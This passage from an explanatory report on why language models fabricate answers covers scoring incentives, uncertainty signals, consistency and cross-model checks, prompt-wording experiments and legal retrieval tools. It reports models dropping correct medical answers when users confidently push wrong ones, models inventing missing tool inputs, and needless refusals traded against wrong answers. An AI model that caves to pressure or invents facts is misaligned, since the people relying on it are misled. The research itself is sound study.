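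Che and colleagues propose removing the decision to abstain from training. Their model always answers and reports its confidence, and training rewards both accuracy and confidence that matches how often the model is right. The company using the model then sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, go further by training the model for accuracy alone and using a separate program to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. They compared this approach with three methods of training models to abstain, using three models and three sets of factual questions and matching the share of questions answered in each comparison. The share of given answers that were wrong was on average 1.5 percentage points lower with their approach than with the best of the three methods,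 and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with the other two.

A result from Zhang and colleagues complicates the case against binary grading. Their training reward gave abstentions no more credit than errors, yet the finished system fabricated less than models trained specifically to abstain. A model that always guesses is tolerable if something else filters its guesses before they reach the user. Filtering requires a reliable estimate of confidence, though, and they found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

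### Objections to the incentive explanation

Developers may build models that guess for the simpler reason that customers like answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters penalise refusals and often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate but hedged one. If so, new scoring rules would not help much, because a developer who followed them would lose users. This is probably partly true of consumer products. gpt-5-thinking-mini left more than half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and many people would find that annoying.

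But a rater who compares two answers on a screen doesn't face the consequences of a wrong one, unlike someone who files a court brief. The raters' preferences are evidence of what pleases people at first sight, but they don't settle what a business should want once it has considered the harm from mistakes.

Real users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that such tests could also use penalties suited to the context, though it is hard to decide how much harm each error does. The problem is smaller for a business, because whoever sets up an assistant can state the confidence threshold once in its standing instructions or apply it outside the model.

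Sorting answers into correct, wrong and unanswered is also crude. If the director was born on 12 October, "some time in autumn" is less useful than the exact date but much better than "3 July", yet binary grading would probably give zero to both the vague answer and the wrong date. Kalai and colleagues chose these simple categories deliberately and would like tests to credit hedged answers too.

The weakest part of the explanation is the link from leaderboards to what models do. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proof shows which strategy scores best, and the open-rubric experiment shows which method a developer would adopt if they cared only about the score. Neither shows that developers make that choice. OpenAI's own example suggests the opposite, since the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate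 on SimpleQA than its predecessor. The evidence on training rewards is stronger, because researchers changed the reward and found that models stopped abstaining.

Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint. Blaming the whole field's tests is convenient for a developer, whose own choices about training also matter, and the best-known example makes one of OpenAI's newer models look good. But anyone can check the proof, and the code and test questions are public. Researchers elsewhere have also found that binary rewards suppress abstention.

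### What buyers can do about it

A buyer can't change how a developer trained a model, but can stop choosing models by accuracy alone. The buyer can estimate L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, then try each model on questions from the actual job and count the correct answers, errors and abstentions. Each model's score is its accuracy minus L times its error rate. A score below zero means the buyer would be better off without the model, at least on that mix of questions.

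Error rates can mislead as badly as accuracy does when no penalty for wrong answers is stated. Zhang and colleagues describe a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model has a lower error rate (0.05% against 8%) but much lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the cautious model scores 4.8 points per 100 questions and the other scores 48. With a penalty of 9, the cautious model scores 4.5 and the other scores zero. Even then, the cautious model isn't necessarily the better choice, because the other might do just as well if it gave only its most confident answers. A buyer could ask the vendor whether customers can adjust the confidence threshold for answering.

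The test needs to be fairly large when wrong answers carry a large penalty. On a 100-question test with a penalty of 9 points per error, five extra errors in place of abstentions lower the score by 45 points, and the number of errors could easily vary by five in either direction by chance.

The buyer also has to accept "I don't know" as a result. A company can easily discourage abstention by accident, for instance by judging an assistant on the share of questions it answers without human help. A vendor paid on that measure has the same reason to prefer guessing as a developer competing on accuracy. The company can remove that reason by scoring a referral to staff above a wrong answer. In the assistant example, sending a pension question to a person instead of answering it automatically saved the company $6 on average, so it could spend up to that much on the person's time.

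## Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

A company can withhold a model's doubtful answers only if something distinguishes them from its reliable ones. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students thought that a model has no grasp of what it writes, which suggests that it can't detect gaps in its knowledge either. Other people expect a model to say it is unsure when asked. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, which would have been a sensible check only if that expectation were correct. Researchers have since found signals inside several models that partly track what the models don't know. But these signals often don't change the answer, and a model's stated confidence is a rough guide at best.

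### A default refusal and a familiar name

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group of components inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a competing signal for familiar people and things, which suppresses this refusal, so the model answers. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the refusal stays active when it is asked about him.

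The researchers tested this account by changing the signals. When they activated the signal for a known answer, or weakened the one for an unknown name, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. They had not changed the question or the training data, so the change in the signals must have caused this answer.

The same failure can happen without any interference. A model may have seen a name often enough to treat it as familiar but learned nothing else about the person. The familiarity signal then suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. A model may fail this way when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, since his name appears on research papers that don't mention when he was born, but nobody has traced that error.

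Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals for whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Adjusting these signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the signals in a pretrained model, but the same signals also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces the familiarity signals and post-training connects them to saying "I don't know".

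Anthropic's result comes from a single model, which is now well behind current ones. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took researchers several hours. The result is good evidence that a familiarity signal can control whether a model answers, but it doesn't show how many everyday fabrications happen because that signal misfires.

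### When the signal to abstain comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They compared answerable questions with three other kinds: questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

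Before a model writes anything, it gives a score to every possible first token. Some tokens begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and Nguyen and colleagues treat all the others as the beginning of an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models then did.

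The margin contains information about whether a question has an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promote answering were more concentrated in the earlier layers of processing, while those that promote abstaining tended to come later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the abstaining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased the share of answerable questions they refused from 32.0% to 41.5%.

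Reading the components worked better than strengthening them. The researchers trained a small separate program to decide from the components' activity whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, against 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were unanswerable, which fits the published figures, the program would still have let through answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer needless refusals rather than fewer unfounded answers. The program also improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not seen in training, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

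These results cover only questions that nobody could answer from the information available, not wrong answers to questions that have a correct one, such as a director's birthday. They also seem to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which a model refuses by default unless something suppresses the refusal. In the smaller open models, the push towards answering tends to build up first. Both accounts could be right, because the two teams used different models, methods and questions, but neither shows that language models in general refuse, or answer, by default.

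Someone using a commercial chatbot through a website can't inspect its internal components, so they can only use methods that work with the text alone.

### Asking how sure it is

OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's calibration shows that the model was better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after it. The chart used the probabilities the model assigned to its exam answers, which are numbers inside the program. When a user asks "How sure are you?", the model generates more text, and it produces an answer like "90%" the same way it produces any other text.

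A model's account of its own workings can be wrong even when its answer is right. Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but developed its method for doing arithmetic separately in training. A model's stated confidence could likewise reflect how people usually express confidence, with little connection to the signals that produced the answer.

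However, such reports sometimes do reflect what is happening inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a known concept in a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports reflected the change. In some scenarios, models noticed the concept and named it correctly. The experiment was necessary because nobody can tell a genuine report from an invented one through conversation alone, which is all a user has when asking a chatbot about its doubts.

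The practical test is whether a model's stated confidence predicts its errors. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tried a structured way of asking eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, for their confidence. The questions were multiple-choice ones from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The model first lists the information it would need to answer, then rates its support for each piece from 0 to 1. It answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold.

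With a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 8.9% of all questions wrongly, down from 13.1% when they were simply asked to reason before answering. The improvement held for all eleven models. But they also abstained on 12.3% of the questions, and Şenol counts about two thirds of those abstentions as lost value. Correct answers fell by 8.2 points, from 86.9% to about 78.7%, while wrong answers fell by 4.2 points. The method is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. It is worthwhile for the company whose assistant loses nine times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one.

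The ratings were not probabilities, and Şenol does not treat them as such. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased abstentions only from 5.4% to 6.2%, but raising it to 0.9 doubled them. The models evidently gave themselves few average ratings between 0.5 and 0.8. A manager who told an assistant to answer only when it was "at least 80% sure" would have no reason to expect 80% of its doubtful answers to be right. The manager would have to choose the threshold by testing the assistant on questions with known answers.

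### Asking the same question again

One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students reasoned that if a repeated question gets a different answer each time, the model is probably guessing. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks a model for the new director's birthday in ten separate conversations. Four answers give 3 July, in various wordings, three give 15 June, two give 1 January and one gives 9 March. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is about 1.85 bits. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. Answers are grouped by meaning because a model can name Canberra as Australia's capital in ten different sentences, and comparing only the wording would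 count these as ten different answers.

The measure detects a model's errors only if they vary when the question is repeated. If a model answers ten times out of ten that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the entropy is zero even though the answer is false.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how common such repeated errors can be. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In 77% of the GPQA results for the full GPT-4.1 model, at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were right slightly more often.

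Rewording the question would have left many of these errors undetected. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who had that question. Ding thinks post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

The 48% is a poor estimate for everyday questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these questions were very hard for it. Having only four options also makes agreement easy, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. Agreement predicted correct answers better on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. Inventing a name, date or citation is more like choosing from AIME's thousand possible answers than from four options. Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer consistency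 check on SimpleQA, which also asks for short answers without options. The check cut the error rates of four newer models by between a third and about two thirds. Most of the remaining errors were ones the models had repeated.

Semantic entropy also did badly at a different task, telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues compared it with their own method, it performed close to chance on average. A model can easily give the same unfounded answer each time it is asked a question with a false premise.

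In a comparison on 50 GPQA questions, Ding found no clear difference between agreement across repeated answers and the model's stated confidence as predictors of correctness. Agreement had the higher correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but the uncertainty was large, and the model gave a usable confidence statement on only 39 of the questions. Asking again is practical because a user can do it with any chatbot, but it requires a new conversation, since in the old one the first answer makes the same answer more likely.

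### Asking a second model

Some British business leaders now use one AI system to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey by the research company GWI, in which 81% of UK business leaders said AI is an everyday tool for them. Some 56% had based an important decision on AI output that they later found to be false or misleading. That figure is self-reported and covers more than fabrication, but it shows why they would want a check.

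A second model can be a very good check on a pure guess. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three unrelated expansions of PGGB, so anyone who asked two of them would have known at least one was wrong. Two models that each picked a birthday at random would agree once in 365 times.

Models can share a tendency toward the same mistake, which makes their wrong answers match more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company,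 and also between accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's errors, although they make fewer.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem for fabrication, because they offer every model the same tempting wrong answers. They more closely resemble a reviewer's usual task of accepting or rejecting a statement that someone else has written.

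Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied that task. They gave 15 open models the same true and false claims to judge. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models' errors were independent, both would accept a false claim with probability p₁p₂, and anything above that comes from shared errors. Suppose that one model accepts 5% of false claims and its checker accepts 10%. The table shows how much the checker helps at different correlations between their errors. Two of these correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who found averages of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family, using one method of reading the models' verdicts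 from their internal activity.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the checker exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

The common advice to choose a checker from another developer helps a little in this example, but in the experiments the benefit was too small to rely on. With one method of reading the verdicts, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Accuracy differences between individual models mattered more, so a buyer should choose the checker that accepts the fewest false claims on the buyer's own material.

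Agreement between the models' written verdicts could also be misleading. Gorbett and colleagues found that in the worst case 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They suggest also asking about the opposite claim, a partial remedy that requires no answer key. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

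Adding more models has a limit too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them or method of picking the best answer could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and any mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure of every model. On GPQA questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models tested failed on 12.7%. Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best one, unless something about the question indicated which model to trust.

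Chen measured whether a group of models can produce more correct answers. A business worried about fabrication can use a second model more modestly, to withhold answers when the two disagree. That can help even if the group is no more accurate than its best member. The check is likely to work better if the second model gets the original question without the first model's answer, because then it has to produce its own answer. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has generated than when both judge fixed claims.

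### Deciding which answers to look up

All of these checks are more useful for finding doubtful answers than for approving good ones. Suppose an analyst has 200 answers from a chatbot, 30 of them wrong, and asking again changes 50 of the answers, including 20 of the wrong ones. Looking up those 50 would find two thirds of the errors with a quarter of the work. The other 150 answers stay the same, but 10 of them are wrong. Whether the analyst should look those up too depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. It might not be worth the time for a list of possible suppliers to telephone, but a lawyer would have to look up every case the chatbot cited.

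I found little direct evidence on how often businesses use such checks in this way, though Kim, Jeong and colleagues surveyed medical and data professionals, and few suggested confidence indicators as a safeguard. Cost may discourage businesses from using the checks, since Şenol's method takes three steps for every question instead of one, and semantic entropy might take ten. Confidence in AI may also discourage them, since managers often decide whether a team will spend money on checking. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees.

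Beliefs about causes could also discourage these checks, although no study has tested this. To someone who blames bad data or a bad prompt, the obvious response is to fix the input and try again. If a chatbot gives two different birthdays for the director, a manager who blames the data may conclude that the company's records conflict, and pay someone to reconcile records that never contained her birthday. A manager who blames the prompt may reword the question until the chatbot gives the same date every time, which removes the only visible sign that the model was guessing.

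## Blaming the prompt, and tests of what instructions change

Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025), in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, asked 62 software engineers, 35 in industry and 27 in universities, what they do when a chatbot gives an unexpected answer. Most of them, 41, said they change the prompt and try again. Another 12 gave the model feedback, two did nothing, and the rest described other strategies, such as switching to a different model or going back to Google.

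Some of the unexpected answers that engineers described were not fabrications. One engineer wanted the model to fill in a single notebook cell and kept getting code for two, and others complained that replies were too long. Rewording the prompt is a sensible response to both problems. But the engineers also reported getting references and software packages that do not exist. One asked how to use a particular function and got a different one that didn't exist. A clearer question will not help much if the model has learned too little about the software.

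The engineers who felt disappointed or guilty often blamed themselves for not writing the right prompt, whereas the angry ones mostly blamed the model. "The better the prompt, the better response," one engineer wrote. Several of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students also blamed poor prompts.

### Why rewording seems to work

When a model is guessing, rewording the question often produces a new answer, which looks like a correction. For example, a programmer might ask for the name of a setting that the model hasn't learned. If four names are equally plausible and the model picks one at random each time, the first answer has a 25% chance of being right. If the programmer rewords the question three times, the chance that at least one of the four answers is right rises to 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. When the code finally runs, the programmer credits the last wording, but sending the original question four times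 would have had the same chance of success.

Programmers at least find out which answer is right, because the code either runs or fails. An analyst who rewords a question about market size gets no such signal and may stop at the first figure that looks reasonable.

One engineer repeated a prompt in different ways, with several corrections, and said the model "decided to reiterate the same wrong response". Someone who blames the prompt can still believe after such a failure that the right wording would have worked. Success stories are just as hard to interpret. *I test AI tools for a living*, an article in Tom's Guide, recommends five prompts for fixing hallucinations, based on its writer's daily use of AI at work. Personal experience like this can't separate the effect of a prompt from luck or a better model unless someone asks the same questions with and without the prompt and counts the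 errors.

Feedback can also make a model change its answer for the wrong reason. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a user confidently asserts a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Posing as a senior physician was the most effective way to change a model's answer. Both models are old, and few users set out to defend a wrong answer. Still, a change of answer under pressure does not prove that the first answer was wrong.

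### A false detail and a one-line caution

Controlled tests avoid these problems by keeping the questions the same and changing only the instructions. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail, for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers ran the cases through six models with standard settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with the temperature set to zero, producing 5,400 answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

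According to Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the caution was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. It cut the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, a drop of one third, though one of the researchers says in the release that it cut errors "nearly in half". The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%.

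Changing the temperature made no significant difference. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. If the most probable continuation is an explanation of how to treat a disease that doesn't exist, removing randomness only makes the model produce that explanation more consistently.

A later test found a much larger effect. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. A single mitigating prompt reduced this to 7.67%. The instruction mattered more for this kind of error than the choice between the two models, since GPT-4o with a caution (23%) did far better than GPT-5 without one.

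More recent evidence also suggests that reminders work. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of 20 models, published in September 2026, in which brief safety reminders lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Nineteen of the models improved. The study measured responses to prepared clinical instructions, not whether the models made up facts, so it supports the general point that a short instruction can change behaviour but doesn't show how much fabrication it would prevent.

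People who blame the prompt can fairly cite these results, but a caution is unusually well suited to the planted-detail tests, because the falsehood is in the prompt and the caution tells the model to be suspicious of the prompt. A question about an unrecorded birthday contains no falsehood to be suspicious of. The planted-detail tests are still realistic enough, since Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a study of nine models and more than a million prompts, which found that models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes.

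All 300 cases also contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't measure how often the caution would make a model question a real laboratory result.

### Short answers and confident questions

Instructions can also increase errors. Giskard, a French company that sells AI testing tools, built a set of tests called Phare and ran it on 17 models in English, French and Spanish. The paper *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on wording.

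The first used 876 questions based on satirical and misleading web content. In one, the user asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, a model replies that Italy will send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan. About half of the questions came with a neutral instruction, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and the rest came with a request for a short answer. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false premise, by up to 20%.

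*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the tests, suggests that a good rebuttal needs space to point out the false premise, explain it and give the correct information. This is plausible but probably incomplete, since "No such plan exists" is shorter than an answer about the Carabinieri. A model may have learned to treat a request for a short answer as a request for its usual kind of answer in fewer words. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

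In the second experiment, models assessed false or controversial claims. Some prompts sounded unsure ("Could it be true that...") and others confident ("I firmly believe that..."). Confident wording significantly reduced the accuracy of 10 of the 17 models, by up to 15%. None of the three Claude models or three Llama models showed a significant effect, which Dora takes as a sign that developers can address the problem in training. But all three Claude models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, so a model that resists a confident user can still be affected by other wording.

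Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, and all three were also among the 17 under test. The researchers reviewed about 100 results from each test by hand to see whether people agreed with the graders. They deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the size of these effects in today's leading models is uncertain. However, RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a different test of users' nudges, in which the latest version of each model was not always the least vulnerable.

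Many of the software engineers wanted shorter answers, and one complained of getting "half a page of ramblings" in reply to a simple question. Given the result on brevity, the obvious remedy of adding "be brief" to every prompt could make false answers more common.

### "Do not hallucinate"

In August 2024, people looking through a test version of Apple's macOS found the instructions Apple had written for its AI features. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) quotes one for a tool that helps users reply to email, which ends "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." The full prompt, which Willison (2024) also reproduces, limits the reply to 50 words, and instructions to be brief made most of the models Giskard tested more prone to fabrication.

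9to5Mac called the instruction "optimistic", arguing that AI systems don't really understand their output and so can't reliably tell whether it is true. That goes slightly too far. Researchers have found signals inside models that partly track gaps in the models' knowledge, and an instruction might make a model respond to those signals more often. Apple's tool also had an easier task than a chatbot answering questions. It received an email, a draft reply and the user's answers to some questions, and only had to rewrite the draft. In that task, "Do not make up factual information" fairly clearly means to add nothing to the supplied text.

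The published prompts don't show whether the words helped, because nobody compared replies with and without them. People still use similar phrases. *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, a blog post on developerled, describes programmers who paste "You do not hallucinate. Make no mistakes" into their prompts, and asserts that this does nothing. That may be right, but it needs testing too.

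The closest evidence comes from *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), which tested an instruction to abstain rather than answer when the model lacked evidence. With this instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered. The study counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model should have abstained, so the zero hallucination rate doesn't mean that every answer was correct.

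For the company whose wrong answers do nine times as much harm as its correct ones do good, each error the instruction prevents offsets nine needless abstentions. "Do not hallucinate" is a weaker instruction because it doesn't tell the model what to do instead. A model can follow "say you don't know if the document doesn't mention it" by comparing the question with the document. It would need an accurate signal of which answers are false to follow "do not hallucinate" on a question about a stranger.

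### One question asked four ways

The table illustrates what a prompt's wording can change. An employee wants to know the birthday of a new finance director, here called Anna Weber. Her birthday is not in the model's training data. The results are predictions based on the evidence so far, not the output of a test.

| What the employee writes | What the wording does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
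| "When is the director's birthday?" | Leaves the person unclear | A question about which director, or an invented date |
| "When is the birthday of Anna Weber, our finance director?" | Resolves the ambiguity | "I don't know", or an invented date |
| The second wording, plus "If you aren't sure, say so. A wrong date does nine times as much harm as a right one does good." | Permits abstention and states the cost of an error | "I don't know" more often, but still some invented dates |
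| The second wording, plus a line from her personnel file giving 12 October | Supplies the fact | 12 October |

The second version is a better prompt than the first by ordinary standards, but a guess is still almost certain to be wrong. The second prompt may even be more dangerous, because a specific question tends to get a specific answer. The third can reduce errors, but it doesn't make the date easier to find or the model's confidence accurate. Kalai and colleagues' models still answered too often when the question stated a penalty. Only the fourth reliably produces the right date, because someone has already looked it up.

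Supplying facts is still useful when the material is long and the task is more than repeating it, such as turning 300 personnel files into a calendar. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* studied ways to enhance GPT-5's context by comparing five set-ups for assigning procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. The model produced 105 hallucinated codes in the worst set-up, 51 in the next, and 8, 6 and 2 in the other three. Some did not exist, and others were real codes that the model had misinterpreted.

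Missing details in a request can also cause fabrication directly. In another part of Phare, models used software tools for a user, and the researchers sometimes left out information that a tool required. Dora's example is a tool that needs a first name, surname and age when the user has given only the names. Accuracy fell more in these cases than under any other change to the request, because models tended to make up the missing value instead of holding back. Blaming the prompt correctly identifies the trigger here, but the error could have been prevented either by a complete request or by a form with a required age field.

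### Staff training or system design

Blaming the prompt holds the person who typed it responsible for the error, though that person may not have seen the whole prompt. A company's chatbot normally adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to what an employee types. Giskard's requests for brevity were in system prompts, and Dora notes that many applications include instructions to keep answers short, to save money and reduce delays. If an administrator adds such an instruction and false answers become more common, employees may conclude that they need to phrase their questions better, when the cause is an instruction they can't read or change.

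Settings can also matter more than the question. In *Configuration over content*, a study presented at a 2026 health economics conference, researchers asked one widely used model to write a review of how common a disease is, at three levels of detail. They ran the same prompts in five configurations that varied the reasoning mode, web search and whether the account was paid. References were either nearly perfect or frequently fabricated depending on the reasoning mode, and the default, non-reasoning and free versions carried a much higher risk of fabrication. The study covers one model and a narrow task, but it suggests that an employee using the free version might do better to switch to a different setting than to keep rewording the request.

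Even the best evidence for prompting favours changing the system over training the staff. An administrator can add Omar and colleagues' one-line caution once for everybody, whereas with training, each employee would have to learn to add it and remember to do so.

System designers can also enforce an instruction instead of relying on the model to follow it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes software that writes short summaries of a hospital patient's condition. The prompt contains every number the summary should mention and instructs the model to add nothing else. A separate filter rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The filter catches an invented blood pressure reading, but a clinician still has to spot a wrong interpretation of a real one.

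Developers can also train this caution into the model. In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel created 31,487 example responses that teach models to admit uncertainty about nonexistent terms, like the ones in Omar and colleagues' cases. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers implicitly rewards models for always responding. A user who blames the prompt has no reason to ask a vendor for such training.

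There is still a good case for prompt training, because it is cheap and addresses misunderstood requests and missing context, which cause many of the bad answers that staff complain about even when nothing is fabricated. The experiments also point to habits worth teaching, such as attaching the relevant record, specifying the person or period, telling the model that "I don't know" is acceptable, and asking "Is it true that...?" instead of stating a belief. But none of the experiments trained employees and then counted false answers at work, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Martinez Montes and Khojah recommend that managers offer training, but also say it remains unclear whether careful prompting is effective for software engineering tasks.

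Prompt training can leave users worse off if it replaces checking. If a course cut an assistant's wrong answers from 15 in 100 to 10, but graduates then stopped checking, they would act on all 10. Shoufan and Esmaeil argue that teaching about AI has to go beyond prompt writing and cover how to detect and respond to hallucinations. Of their students' comments about verifying answers, 30% described going back to the same model, for example by asking it to elaborate or to state its confidence. The engineers seemed to want help with checking too. When asked what would improve their experience, two mentioned training, while 16 wanted more transparency about things such as the model's sources and confidence.

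A company can test whether its own standing instructions work. Omar and colleagues suggest that hospitals use invented terms to test AI systems before clinical use. An insurer could easily adapt this method by writing 100 questions about its policies, half of them mentioning a clause that doesn't exist, and running them with and without the instruction it wants to test. Comparing the two runs would show how many fabrications the instruction prevents when the clause is invented and how many good answers it blocks when the clause is real.

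## Legal research tools that search real documents and still err

If a prompt asks for the finance director's birthday and includes the line from the personnel file that gives it, the model should answer correctly. Retrieval software automates this by finding the line and adding it to the prompt. People who think models make things up because they lack the right documents therefore expect retrieval to solve the problem.

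Companies that sell legal research tools encouraged this belief. Casetext wrote in 2023 that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts", because it answers from reliable sources or not at all. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes these claims and reports a spring 2024 test of three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

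### How retrieval works and where it fails

Before anyone asks a question, the software usually cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. Some systems match keywords instead, or do both. The software then adds the chosen passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

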